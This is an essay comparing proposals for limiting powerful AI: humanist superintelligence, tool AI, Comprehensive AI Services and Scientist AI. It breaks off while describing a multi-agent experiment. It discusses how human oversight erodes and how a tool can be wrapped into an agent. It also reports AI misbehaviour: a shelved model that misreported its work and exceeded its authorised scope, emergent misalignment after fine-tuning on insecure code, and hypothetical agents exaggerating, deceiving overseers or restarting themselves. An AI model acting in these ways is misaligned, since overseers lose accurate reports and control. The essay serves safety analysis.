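# Suleyman's humanist superintelligence compared with tool AI, comprehensive AI services and Scientist AI

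## What Suleyman's humanist superintelligence would limit

Humanist superintelligence is a proposal for very capable AI that people control by restricting it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published the proposal in November 2025. He wants systems that work in particular fields, have little autonomy and do not improve themselves indefinitely.

Three earlier proposals also limit what an AI can be in return for safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which produces information or plans and leaves people to act on them. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems with bounded tasks can together do whatever one general system could. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals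 in the world. Whether such limits are worth accepting depends on whether they make a system safe, and on what keeps them in place once the system is capable and its customers want more from it.

### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence usually means AI that performs far beyond humans at all tasks. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) starts from that sense but also uses the word for systems that outdo people within one domain, as in "medical superintelligence". Chess programs are superintelligent in this narrower sense. They have beaten the best human players for decades, and nobody worries about containing them, because they can only play chess. Much of the appeal of Suleyman's proposal comes from the idea that a system can be superhuman in one domain and safe because it is limited to that domain.

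An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal. A coding system that edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again is an agent, while a chatbot that explains a programming error is barely one. A system self-improves when it makes itself or its successors more capable, for instance by writing better training software. The worry is that a better system will also be better at improving, so the process will speed up until its human supervisors can no longer keep up.

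Suleyman distinguishes two ways of staying safe around such a system. Containment means to "secure and control" it, which should prevent harm even if the system would do harm given the chance. Alignment means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them even when it could. He argues that people would have to manage both "constantly, in perpetuity" for a superintelligence that keeps improving, and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met can give a reassuring account of how to do this.

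### Three limits and one argument

Suleyman wants to build an alternative, but he words its limits loosely. He describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and "tend" allows exceptions. He was firmer the same month in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence" (Suleyman, 2025). He doesn't explain in either piece how wide a domain may be or who decides.

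The essay promises "real restrictions" on autonomy, and the article rules out "an unbounded entity with total autonomy". These phrases leave open how much autonomy would be allowed. An agent that worked unsupervised for a week before reporting back would have a great deal of autonomy but still fall well short of total autonomy.

The limit on self-improvement is the least developed. In the essay, Suleyman mainly describes the danger of "autonomous, constantly evolving and improving systems" whose behaviour nobody can foresee. He comes closer to a rule in the summary of the Project Syndicate article, where he rejects systems that can "endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes". Because of the word "endlessly", a model that writes part of its successor's code does not obviously break this rule if a manager approves the result.

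Only one sentence in the essay connects the limits to safety. Suleyman writes that humanist superintelligence would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" because it would be a series of focused, domain-specific systems. He doesn't explain how narrowing the domain would do this. The omission matters because he also promises that such AI will serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", so the domain limit would have to work even without a solution to alignment. His confidence also varies. Early in the essay, he says humanist superintelligence delivers the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks", but near the end he hopes it can avoid "some of the risks".

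Suleyman leaves open what would make a narrow system safe, but there are at least two possibilities. It might be safe through ignorance, like the chess program, which lacks the knowledge and skills to do harm outside its field. Or it might be safe through confinement: the system could do many things, but its builders connect it only to the few inputs and outputs its job needs. Ignorance is a property of the system itself, whereas confinement depends on the software and people around it and lasts only as long as they maintain it.

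### A medical system built from a general model

The example is MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, describes the system and the test built for it. The test turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The person or AI system being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases findings only on request. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a blank answer could be a clue. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, and the software adds up the price of the tests plus $300 for each visit.

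MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel debates and agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel decides the final answer.

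Nori and colleagues report these averages, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with cost control | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The gap between the machine and the doctors is large, but the doctors worked under unusual conditions. The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, so no specialist took part. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, with good reason, since the published answers are online. The 19.9% therefore measures what a lone generalist can do from memory. In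 practice, a generalist would look things up or refer such a patient to a specialist. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, though the AI systems did, if anything, slightly better on those than on the full set.

Suleyman writes in his essay that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but that figure was their average, and the best of them reached 41%. The set also contains no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds a disease that is not there.

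The second row of the table matters most for the safety argument. A general-purpose language model with a few lines of instructions already got 78.6% of the cases right. The five-doctor panel, without a budget limit, added 3.3 percentage points. For o3, that gain was not statistically significant, though the savings were. Nori and colleagues developed the panel mostly on GPT-4.1, another general OpenAI model, and found that it also helped models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. They did not change any model's weights, the numbers set during training that store what a model has learned. All of MAI-DxO's medical content beyond what the general model had already learned is in the prompts and the list of permitted moves.

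So MAI-DxO is domain-specific in its use but general in its abilities. The model that diagnoses a rare infection can also write software or draft a persuasive letter if prompted differently. Nori and colleagues attribute MAI-DxO's superhuman score to breadth, a "polymathic ability to reason across specialties". It therefore can't be safe through ignorance, as a chess program is. Confining it may still help, because a system that can only ask questions, order tests and name a disease has few ways to do harm other than by practising bad medicine. But that protection depends on the interface and whoever guards it, so Suleyman needs to explain how the interface would be guarded to support his claim about focused systems.

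MAI-DxO also provides little information about the autonomy limit. In the experiment, it is an agent with a short list of actions, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order until it is ready to commit to a diagnosis, and no doctor approves the steps. A hospital could require a physician to approve each order before it is carried out, but that arrangement was not part of the experiment.

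The essay's other examples stretch the word "domain" further. Suleyman wants an AI companion for everyone, which would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported". To do this well, a companion has to know something about almost everything and act in many of its user's affairs, so the domain limit excludes hardly anything and the autonomy limit starts to restrict what it can do. Clean energy, another of his examples, is a single problem that spans several sciences, since he expects AI to help with batteries, power grids, new materials, carbon removal and nuclear fusion. His definition treats "problem-oriented" and "domain specific" as though they meant the same thing, but big problems tend to cross domains, and the biggest are the ones for which people most want a superintelligence.

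### The models of 2026

Microsoft had only recently become free to build such systems. When Suleyman announced his new superintelligence team, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all tasks, and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman wanted to build more than specialist systems. He told Business Insider that Microsoft had to "train frontier models of all scales", in remarks that also appear in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

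The first large result came on 2 June 2026, at the time of Microsoft's Build developer conference, when Suleyman (2026) presented seven models under the MAI name in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Several are narrow, as a chess program is. The transcription model, for example, only turns speech into text. But the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model that he recommends for its software engineering and mathematics, and systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* lists it as a general-purpose, agentic language model. MAI-Code-1-Flash, from the same training line, is a coding agent for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant.

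Microsoft leaves specialisation until after a general model has been built. Under the name Frontier Tuning, it lets customers train MAI models by trial and reward on records of their own work, so that a general model becomes good at one company's procedures. Whether narrow training also keeps a model's behaviour narrow is a separate, experimental question. The health model planned with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, comes closest to what the essay described. The clinic will own the model and use it internally first. But the stated aim is still "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning", and Suleyman does not say whether the model will start from a general one.

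The "hill-climbing machine" in the title of the June post bears on the third limit. Suleyman defines it as "an organization that can continuously improve, cycle after cycle", with more computing power and better data each time. People run this loop, so it is not the runaway process he warned of in 2025. But he sets no ceiling on it, and he expects the computing power behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. As coding agents take over more of the work in such a loop, it becomes harder to tell an organisation that improves its models from models that improve themselves. The limit would need a rule about how much of that work the models may do. The post contains no such rule, and Suleyman closes instead by demanding that these systems "must remain tools".

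### The draft Code of Conduct

Three months later, on 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, with six weeks for public comment. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). In an interview with Reuters, Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

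*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the chain of command that the Code sets up. The Code itself ranks first, followed by the policies of operators (the companies and individuals who build products on the models) and then the preferences of users. Text that a model reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a message from another AI system, has no authority by default. This is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read.

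Several rules show what a limit on autonomy could mean in practice. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping condition, and once that condition is met it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. It should have only the access to computer systems that its task requires, and it should announce operations with lasting effects before running them. Hennis notes that if a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the Code, it is supposed to fail.

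*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a model must also stay within the bounds its operator has requested and may not expand its goals on its own. If it hands work to other AI systems, these sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict and must also obey an order to shut down. Otherwise, a model could get around its own limits by delegating forbidden work.

This differs considerably from the domain limit of 2025. The essay described systems built for a particular field, such as medicine or energy. Under the Code, the operator chooses the field, within the red lines, and can change it from one day to the next. On self-improvement, the nearest rule in Gibson's account forbids "deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing mechanisms to evade human oversight". Because that rule is aimed at evasion, a model could openly help to build a stronger successor without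 breaking it.

Microsoft is not yet using the Code to train models, and it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. No revised version had appeared by early December. The draft describes itself as a "north star" and disclaims any guarantee about how models perform today. It also covers only the MAI models, and Hennis points to a glossary line that excludes other companies' models that Microsoft merely uses or hosts. That line would exclude MAI-DxO in the form that scored 85.5%, because it ran on an OpenAI model.

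### From cannot to will not

In his 2025 essay, Suleyman promised an AI "that won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box". The two verbs describe different kinds of safety. An AI that can't do something lacks the skill or the access, while one that merely won't has both, so safety depends on how it behaves. Suleyman first presented the domain limit as a restriction on what the AI could do. Most of the Code instead describes how a capable general model ought to behave, and Microsoft intends to use it to guide the development of such models.

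Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a payment system and to stop after two hours. The company can enforce some of this without trusting the agent, by giving it a password that opens only the test version of the system and running a timer on another machine that cuts it off. But the company also needs the agent not to leave behind a program that restarts it later, and not to describe its work misleadingly in the log. Outside checks will catch some of these problems, and the company relies on the agent's training to prevent the rest.

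Training a model to respect limits reliably, even when it could get away with ignoring them, is a large part of the alignment problem. Suleyman argued that focused systems would make that problem less severe. A general model under a code of conduct loses most or all of that advantage, and he had admitted that nobody has a reassuring answer to the problem. He also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which gives any company a reason to loosen the outside controls that slow its agents down. Such controls can enforce the autonomy limit more directly than the others, since an operator can withhold passwords and the power to act from a model of any ability.

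## Tool AI: does withholding autonomy make a system safe?

Holden Karnofsky's tool AI has no autonomy to act and leaves every action to people. He developed the idea in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the two published the exchange as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). A year later he used the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long critique of a small research group that wanted to build "Friendly AI", an agent whose goals its designers had shown to be good for people. The part about tools also appeared separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

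His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change a setting and get another. He saw no reason to expect trickery, because the program isn't built to bring about any result in the world. He thought nearly all software works this way and that a general intelligence probably would too.

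On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that best serves a stated aim. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent performs it. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can choose to write a program that only explains the action.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Karnofsky sent Tallinn a sketch of such a program in May 2011. With plainer names for its parts, it runs like this:

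```
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if this score is the highest so far, remember the action
report the remembered action
```

The first line turns a request into a scoring rule that gives high numbers to outcomes the user would like. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions that is far too long for any human to consider.

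Most of the intelligence is in "predict", which estimates what would happen if someone took the action. It uses a fixed body of data and doesn't collect more. Karnofsky imagined it as the human way of making predictions, copied onto better hardware, and he thought it was the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do. The next two lines score the predicted outcome and keep the best action found so far. The program doesn't carry out the best action. Its last line only displays it, much as Google Maps displays a route, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

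Tallinn pointed out that this would be easy to change. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best data to send over the internet to achieve a goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that the extension would probably be easy. He also called the tool "enormously dangerous", since it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. He was therefore defending only the claim that a tool would be safe for well-meaning users who let other people check them.

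Tallinn also argued that a tool AI is either a narrow system, safe only because it is much worse than people at something crucial, such as programming, or a general system that seems safe because everyone pictures it answering a narrow question. Karnofsky didn't accept that his tool had to be narrow, so, like MAI-DxO, it would be safe only through confinement.

Karnofsky was more specific about self-improvement than Suleyman has been. He suggested that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of ability, and that the result would be another tool.

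### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that no program can try every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, for which computer scientists took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They succeeded by inventing new algorithms and running them. A planner that outdid humanity would have to do similar original research and write its own code. Its answers would then depend on which solutions its search could easily produce, as well as on the user's goal. An agent needs the same powerful search, and ending the search with a report instead of an action doesn't make it easier to specify correctly.

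He then listed four "magical" parts that the sketch names without explaining. One works out what the user wants, one models the world, one finds a good plan without trying every possible plan, and one explains the plan. An agent needs at least the first three, so anyone who could build them safely for a tool would already have done much of the work of building a safe agent.

His best argument is about how a tool would explain its recommendations. If a user asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool output a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people couldn't work out for themselves whether the protein would even fold as predicted. After a dozen answers like this, the designers would require plans to be understandable. The program would then have to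 select wording for its effect on the reader, which needs a scoring rule too. A rule that rewards good outcomes would also reward a useful lie, while one that rewards accurate beliefs would also reward a gloomy prediction that comes true because the patient believed it.

Yudkowsky also disputed the forecast that software would continue to seek human approval before acting. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

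Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed routine with no goal of its own could print the program's plan. People would then question the program about the plan's effects and adjust the program until the plan looked safe. They would carry out the plan by other means, and automate more only after many successes. Yudkowsky objected that a question about effects is really about the effects people care about, since a complete list would never end. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and a program without the information that people value music might leave this out. Karnofsky answered that programmers had often solved such problems with good interfaces, including Google Maps.

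Karnofsky's proposal survives much of this criticism. His loop was only a schematic, and a tool with a clever, incomplete search still produces a report instead of acting. The proposal also tolerates some misunderstanding of the goal, because a user who sees a bad plan can reject it, as a driver rejects a bad route. But safety then depends almost entirely on the user's judgement, and here Yudkowsky's objection succeeds. People are worst at judging the plans that are furthest beyond what they could have devised themselves, and those plans are the reason to build the system. Yudkowsky was also right that much software acts without asking, which weakens Karnofsky's forecast but doesn't make a tool less safe if somebody does build one. He admitted, however, that he had made little progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

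Karnofsky later became more doubtful about tool AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why AI experts were unconcerned about the risks, but dropped that explanation after getting to know the field. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives two technical reasons for doubting the tool approach. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its output. He still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

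Today's agents built on language models keep half of his design. The model writes out a request, such as an email to send, and separate software carries it out, so a developer can still have a person review the request first. But these agents lack the fixed, goal-free reporting routine, so the explanation that person reads usually comes from the same network that made the plan.

### Why people build agents anyway

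Tallinn warned in 2011 that competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans. The essayist Gwern Branwen developed this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

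Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes for each proposal, and so can check 240 in an eight-hour day. A company whose system makes 10,000 proposals a day then needs about 42 reviewers. It could save money by shortening the reviews or checking only a sample, and still truthfully say that people oversee the system. At 20 seconds per proposal, seven reviewers are enough. If the company checks one proposal in a hundred, at two minutes each, one person can finish in under four hours.

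The overseers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players once contributed a great deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes just a wrong click. He expects a similar loss of skill wherever people mostly follow a machine's advice, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

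Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience to learn when to hold back, it should at least match a tool. It can do better where acting helps it learn. For example, a system might have to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within 1% of the possible range. It needs on the order of 100 tests if they are chosen at random, but about seven if it can choose each test to halve the remaining range. For a precision of 0.1%, the numbers are roughly 1,000 and ten. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

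This second argument is a weaker objection to limiting autonomy than it seems. Gwern counts many choices made inside the computer as actions, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. A system could make all of these choices and still leave every action outside the computer to people. The argument is stronger when the system needs knowledge from outside, such as from experiments or web searches. Karnofsky was willing to allow a few safe ways of collecting data and to drop particular human reviews once they had proved unnecessary. These exceptions are sensible engineering, but a company that keeps making them for long enough ends up with an agent.

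A tool AI could also correctly advise its owner to let it do the job itself. *Tools want to become agents*, a short argument from 2014, notes that the best plan makes the best use of everything the owner has, and the owner's most capable resource may be the AI.

Karnofsky's answer to the pressure of competition did little to defend tools. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an unsafe agent for the sake of power would also ignore any theory of how to make it friendly, so the world needed security measures to stop people from launching such agents. He didn't say who would impose them. A careful developer can use his design to decide what to leave out of a system, but it gives no one the power to stop others from launching unsafe agents.

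### The agents of 2026

Suleyman said that people would have to give up some capability to stay in charge, and called this "a very tough tradeoff", according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster, which is close to Gwern's economic argument. Albergotti sees some commercial pressure in the other direction, because Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extraordinarily reliable. That may well be true of a company automating its accounts.

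In the consumer market, however, companies are selling agents that can act. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. In 2011 Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the power to act only when they were very confident it was safe.

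The case of GPT-6.1 Astra casts doubt on how confident anyone can be that withholding autonomy makes a system safe. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters also reported the decision that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal's story, says the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done and worse at "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking the user and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

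Microsoft's Code of Conduct requires the same kind of restraint by forbidding a model to expand its own goals. OpenAI had strong reasons to train this restraint into its model, but the model showed less of it than its predecessor. So a developer can't assume that a limit learned by one model will carry over to the next. The dishonesty is a problem even in a system that only proposes actions, because a reviewer relies on a true account of what the system has done so far.

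Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would have expected something like this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven and more like agents. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that pattern, though one model can't establish it. OpenAI did, however, release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit because its tests found the problem and it gave up a launch that was only weeks away. The limit that held in this case was the company's decision not to release the model, which didn't depend on the model's cooperation.

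### Approving what a doctor cannot check

Yudkowsky and Gwern made these arguments before Suleyman published his proposal, so applying them to humanist superintelligence goes beyond what they wrote. Medicine is a good test. Suppose a hospital has a medical superintelligence that may only recommend treatments, and a physician must sign every order.

This would work well for many recommendations. If the system names a rare infection, a laboratory can often confirm it, even if the physician hadn't thought of it. But suppose the system designs a new protein for a patient with an unusual cancer, and the physician can't follow its reasoning. She could refuse everything she doesn't understand, but then the hospital loses the benefit of the system's superhuman abilities. She could sign because the system has usually been right, but then her signature adds no new information about this patient. Or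 the hospital could test the protein in the laboratory and then in a clinical trial, which could take years but would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the system's explanation.

Her disagreement might not count for much either. Suppose she and the system performed as in the MAI-DxO experiment, where the system got 85.5% of cases right and unaided physicians got 19.9%. She would be right and the system wrong in at most 14.5% of cases, while the system would be right and she wrong in at least 65.6%. A physician who knew these odds would soon stop overruling the system, even in cases where she was right.

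Her signature still provides some protection. She may be unable to judge whether the protein will work, but she can see what kind of action the system is proposing. If a cancer treatment supposedly requires access to the hospital's payroll, she can refuse without knowing any biochemistry. The hospital's ordering software can also reject unsigned orders whatever the model has learned, so this limit, unlike GPT-6.1 Astra's, doesn't depend on trained restraint.

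Requiring approval also slows harm down. A reviewer who handles 240 orders a day can approve at most 240 bad ones in that time, whereas an unsupervised agent might issue all 10,000 within minutes. If the first patients fall ill quickly, the hospital has time to stop the remaining orders. The delay helps much less with a drug that damages the heart five years later, and it gets shorter each time a manager shortens the review.

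Suleyman's "real restrictions on autonomy" would therefore have to specify which actions always need human approval, and what independent evidence must support an order that no physician can judge. The second requirement would cause the longer delay. A competitor that skipped the laboratory tests would treat patients years sooner, and its system might look just as safe until something went wrong.

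## Comprehensive AI Services: do narrow tasks keep the whole system bounded?

Eric Drexler would build a medical superintelligence as many systems rather than one, dividing the hospital's work so that each system finishes one task and passes its results along. He called this approach Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

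Comprehensive AI services is the closest of the three older designs to Suleyman's "series" of focused systems. But Drexler also meant it as a forecast, since he thought AI development was already heading towards services and that people would have little reason to build a general agent. He also differed from Suleyman on self-improvement, which he expected and thought people could manage.

### What bounds a service

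A service is an AI system that performs a task for a person or another system. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. Developers score the system only on the translation and its cost, so it gains nothing by influencing later events. He wanted tasks to be limited in "space, time, and scope", and training to penalise systems for using computing power or causing side effects.

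Drexler expected services to stay narrow largely because unneeded abilities take up memory and computing time, so developers who train for efficiency will tend to remove them. He wrote that an efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. Engineers can also control what information enters and leaves each service, even if they can't understand its inner workings, and a service can't pass on information it never had. A monitor can raise the alarm if a system that organises food production starts calling services for making neurotoxins.

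Under the argument from economy, a service would be safe because of its ignorance, while the controls at its edges would confine it. Drexler, however, limited a service's task and didn't need it to be ignorant of the world. A chess program has both a narrow task and very limited knowledge, but a translator benefits from knowing psychology, history and chemistry. He thought it could know more than any person and still do nothing but translate.

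### From a request to a drug

Other writers had used "cure cancer" as an example of a dangerous goal, because an agent with only that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would sensibly treat biomedical research as one task for one system. He also sketched a chain of services for engineering design, and a roughly similar chain could work for developing a drug.

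Doctors tell a conversational service that they need a pill against a resistant infection, and answer its questions about doses and side effects. A second service turns the answers into measurable requirements, such as a limit on kidney damage. A generator proposes molecules, a simulator predicts how they behave in the body, and a scoring service ranks them. These three services repeat the process until they use up a fixed amount of computing time. Other services plan the laboratory tests. People decide whether to fund the project, whether to test the drug on animals and patients, and whether to approve it, as the law already requires for much of this work. The results go into a library that later projects can use.

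Suppose the simulator is bad at predicting kidney damage. The developers can use another service to build a better one, because building AI systems is also a task. Drexler's claim that the services are collectively general depends on this step. No single service can do everything, but a collection that can produce a new service for any new task has no obvious gap in its abilities. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", means in effect the same as the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

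### One general model, many jobs

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it might be cheaper to build those abilities once instead of separately for each service.

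Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed in 2019 that collections of services would come first. But he expected a single system trained on a whole task to overtake them once developers had enough data and computing power, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler answered that a unified agent looks simpler only because its parts are hidden, and that whatever connects its skills could also connect separate services. He also expected few useful links between fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek.

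Language models have largely proved Ngo and Shah right on this point. In 2023, Drexler conceded that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. But he was somewhat reassured that developers can easily give a general model a narrow role, and he still saw no good argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a team of focused ones.

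The leading models of 2026 are general, and they tend to improve in many domains at once. Developers first train them to predict text, and measure their errors as "pretraining loss". Reductions in this loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. This complicates a domain limit, because a company that improves its base model to build a better medical system will probably improve the model's hacking skills too, and then has to keep the medical product from using them. Drexler's economic argument here favours general models instead of narrow ones, because it is cheaper to reuse one general model than to train a narrow one for every job.

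Further training on a narrow task doesn't reliably make such a model's behaviour narrow either. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

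The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user wanted the code for teaching a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. One plausible explanation is that the original model learned something general about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user.

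We can learn little from this experiment about systems that were narrow from the start. A chess program trained on bad moves would play bad chess, but it has no views about humanity for the training to change. Ordinary specialisation does not usually have this effect either, and a model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. The result matters for companies that specialise general models, as Microsoft does when it tunes its models on customers' records. If those records include cases of employees cutting corners and hiding it, Microsoft would have good reason to test the tuned model on subjects far from the customer's business.

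### The service that runs the others

Even if every service is safe, something has to choose between them and combine their work. Ngo expected this to require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. An "overseer" service with a goal of its own could use all the other services to pursue it. He also expected companies to remove people who no longer improved the results. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the owners might hand the company to a system whose goal is to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and, according to Ngo, considered it more relevant than the other threats.

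Shah suggested that even long projects could be divided into bounded tasks. One service would think for an hour and write a plan, and another would carry out the next step. Wei Dai, a researcher who had read the report in draft, asked why a plan to cure cancer couldn't include deceiving anyone who might stop it. Limiting the thinking to an hour doesn't limit the plan's effects over the next ten years. Shah accepted this, though he suspected that the problem would be easier to deal with in a plan than inside an agent, since people can at least read a plan before anyone acts on it.

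People can judge a plan only if the planner describes it honestly, and Drexler had a useful idea for removing the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 points if a doctor uses it, and an honest description persuades her half the time. If developers score the planner on results, it averages 5 points by being honest and 9 by exaggerating enough to persuade her 90% of the time. If they instead score how well the treatment works when she uses it, the planner gets 10 points either way and has no reason to exaggerate.

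This removes one incentive for the useful lie that Yudkowsky worried about in tool AI. It still requires someone to measure how good the treatment is, which may take years. Drexler also warned that competition could reward advice that customers like over advice that helps them.

Drexler warned that connected services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors" and said the conditions for avoiding this needed further study. He never claimed that bounded parts guarantee a bounded whole, and Suleyman's limit on each system's domain doesn't guarantee one either. Ngo directed his objection at Drexler, not Suleyman, but a series of focused medical and energy systems would also need something to coordinate them. Suleyman doesn't say whether the coordinator would be limited to a domain.

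### When every agent stays within its task

A recent experiment found that agents can also stay too strictly within their boundaries. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either one AI agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager split the work into eight pieces, one for each of eight coding agents. All nine ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

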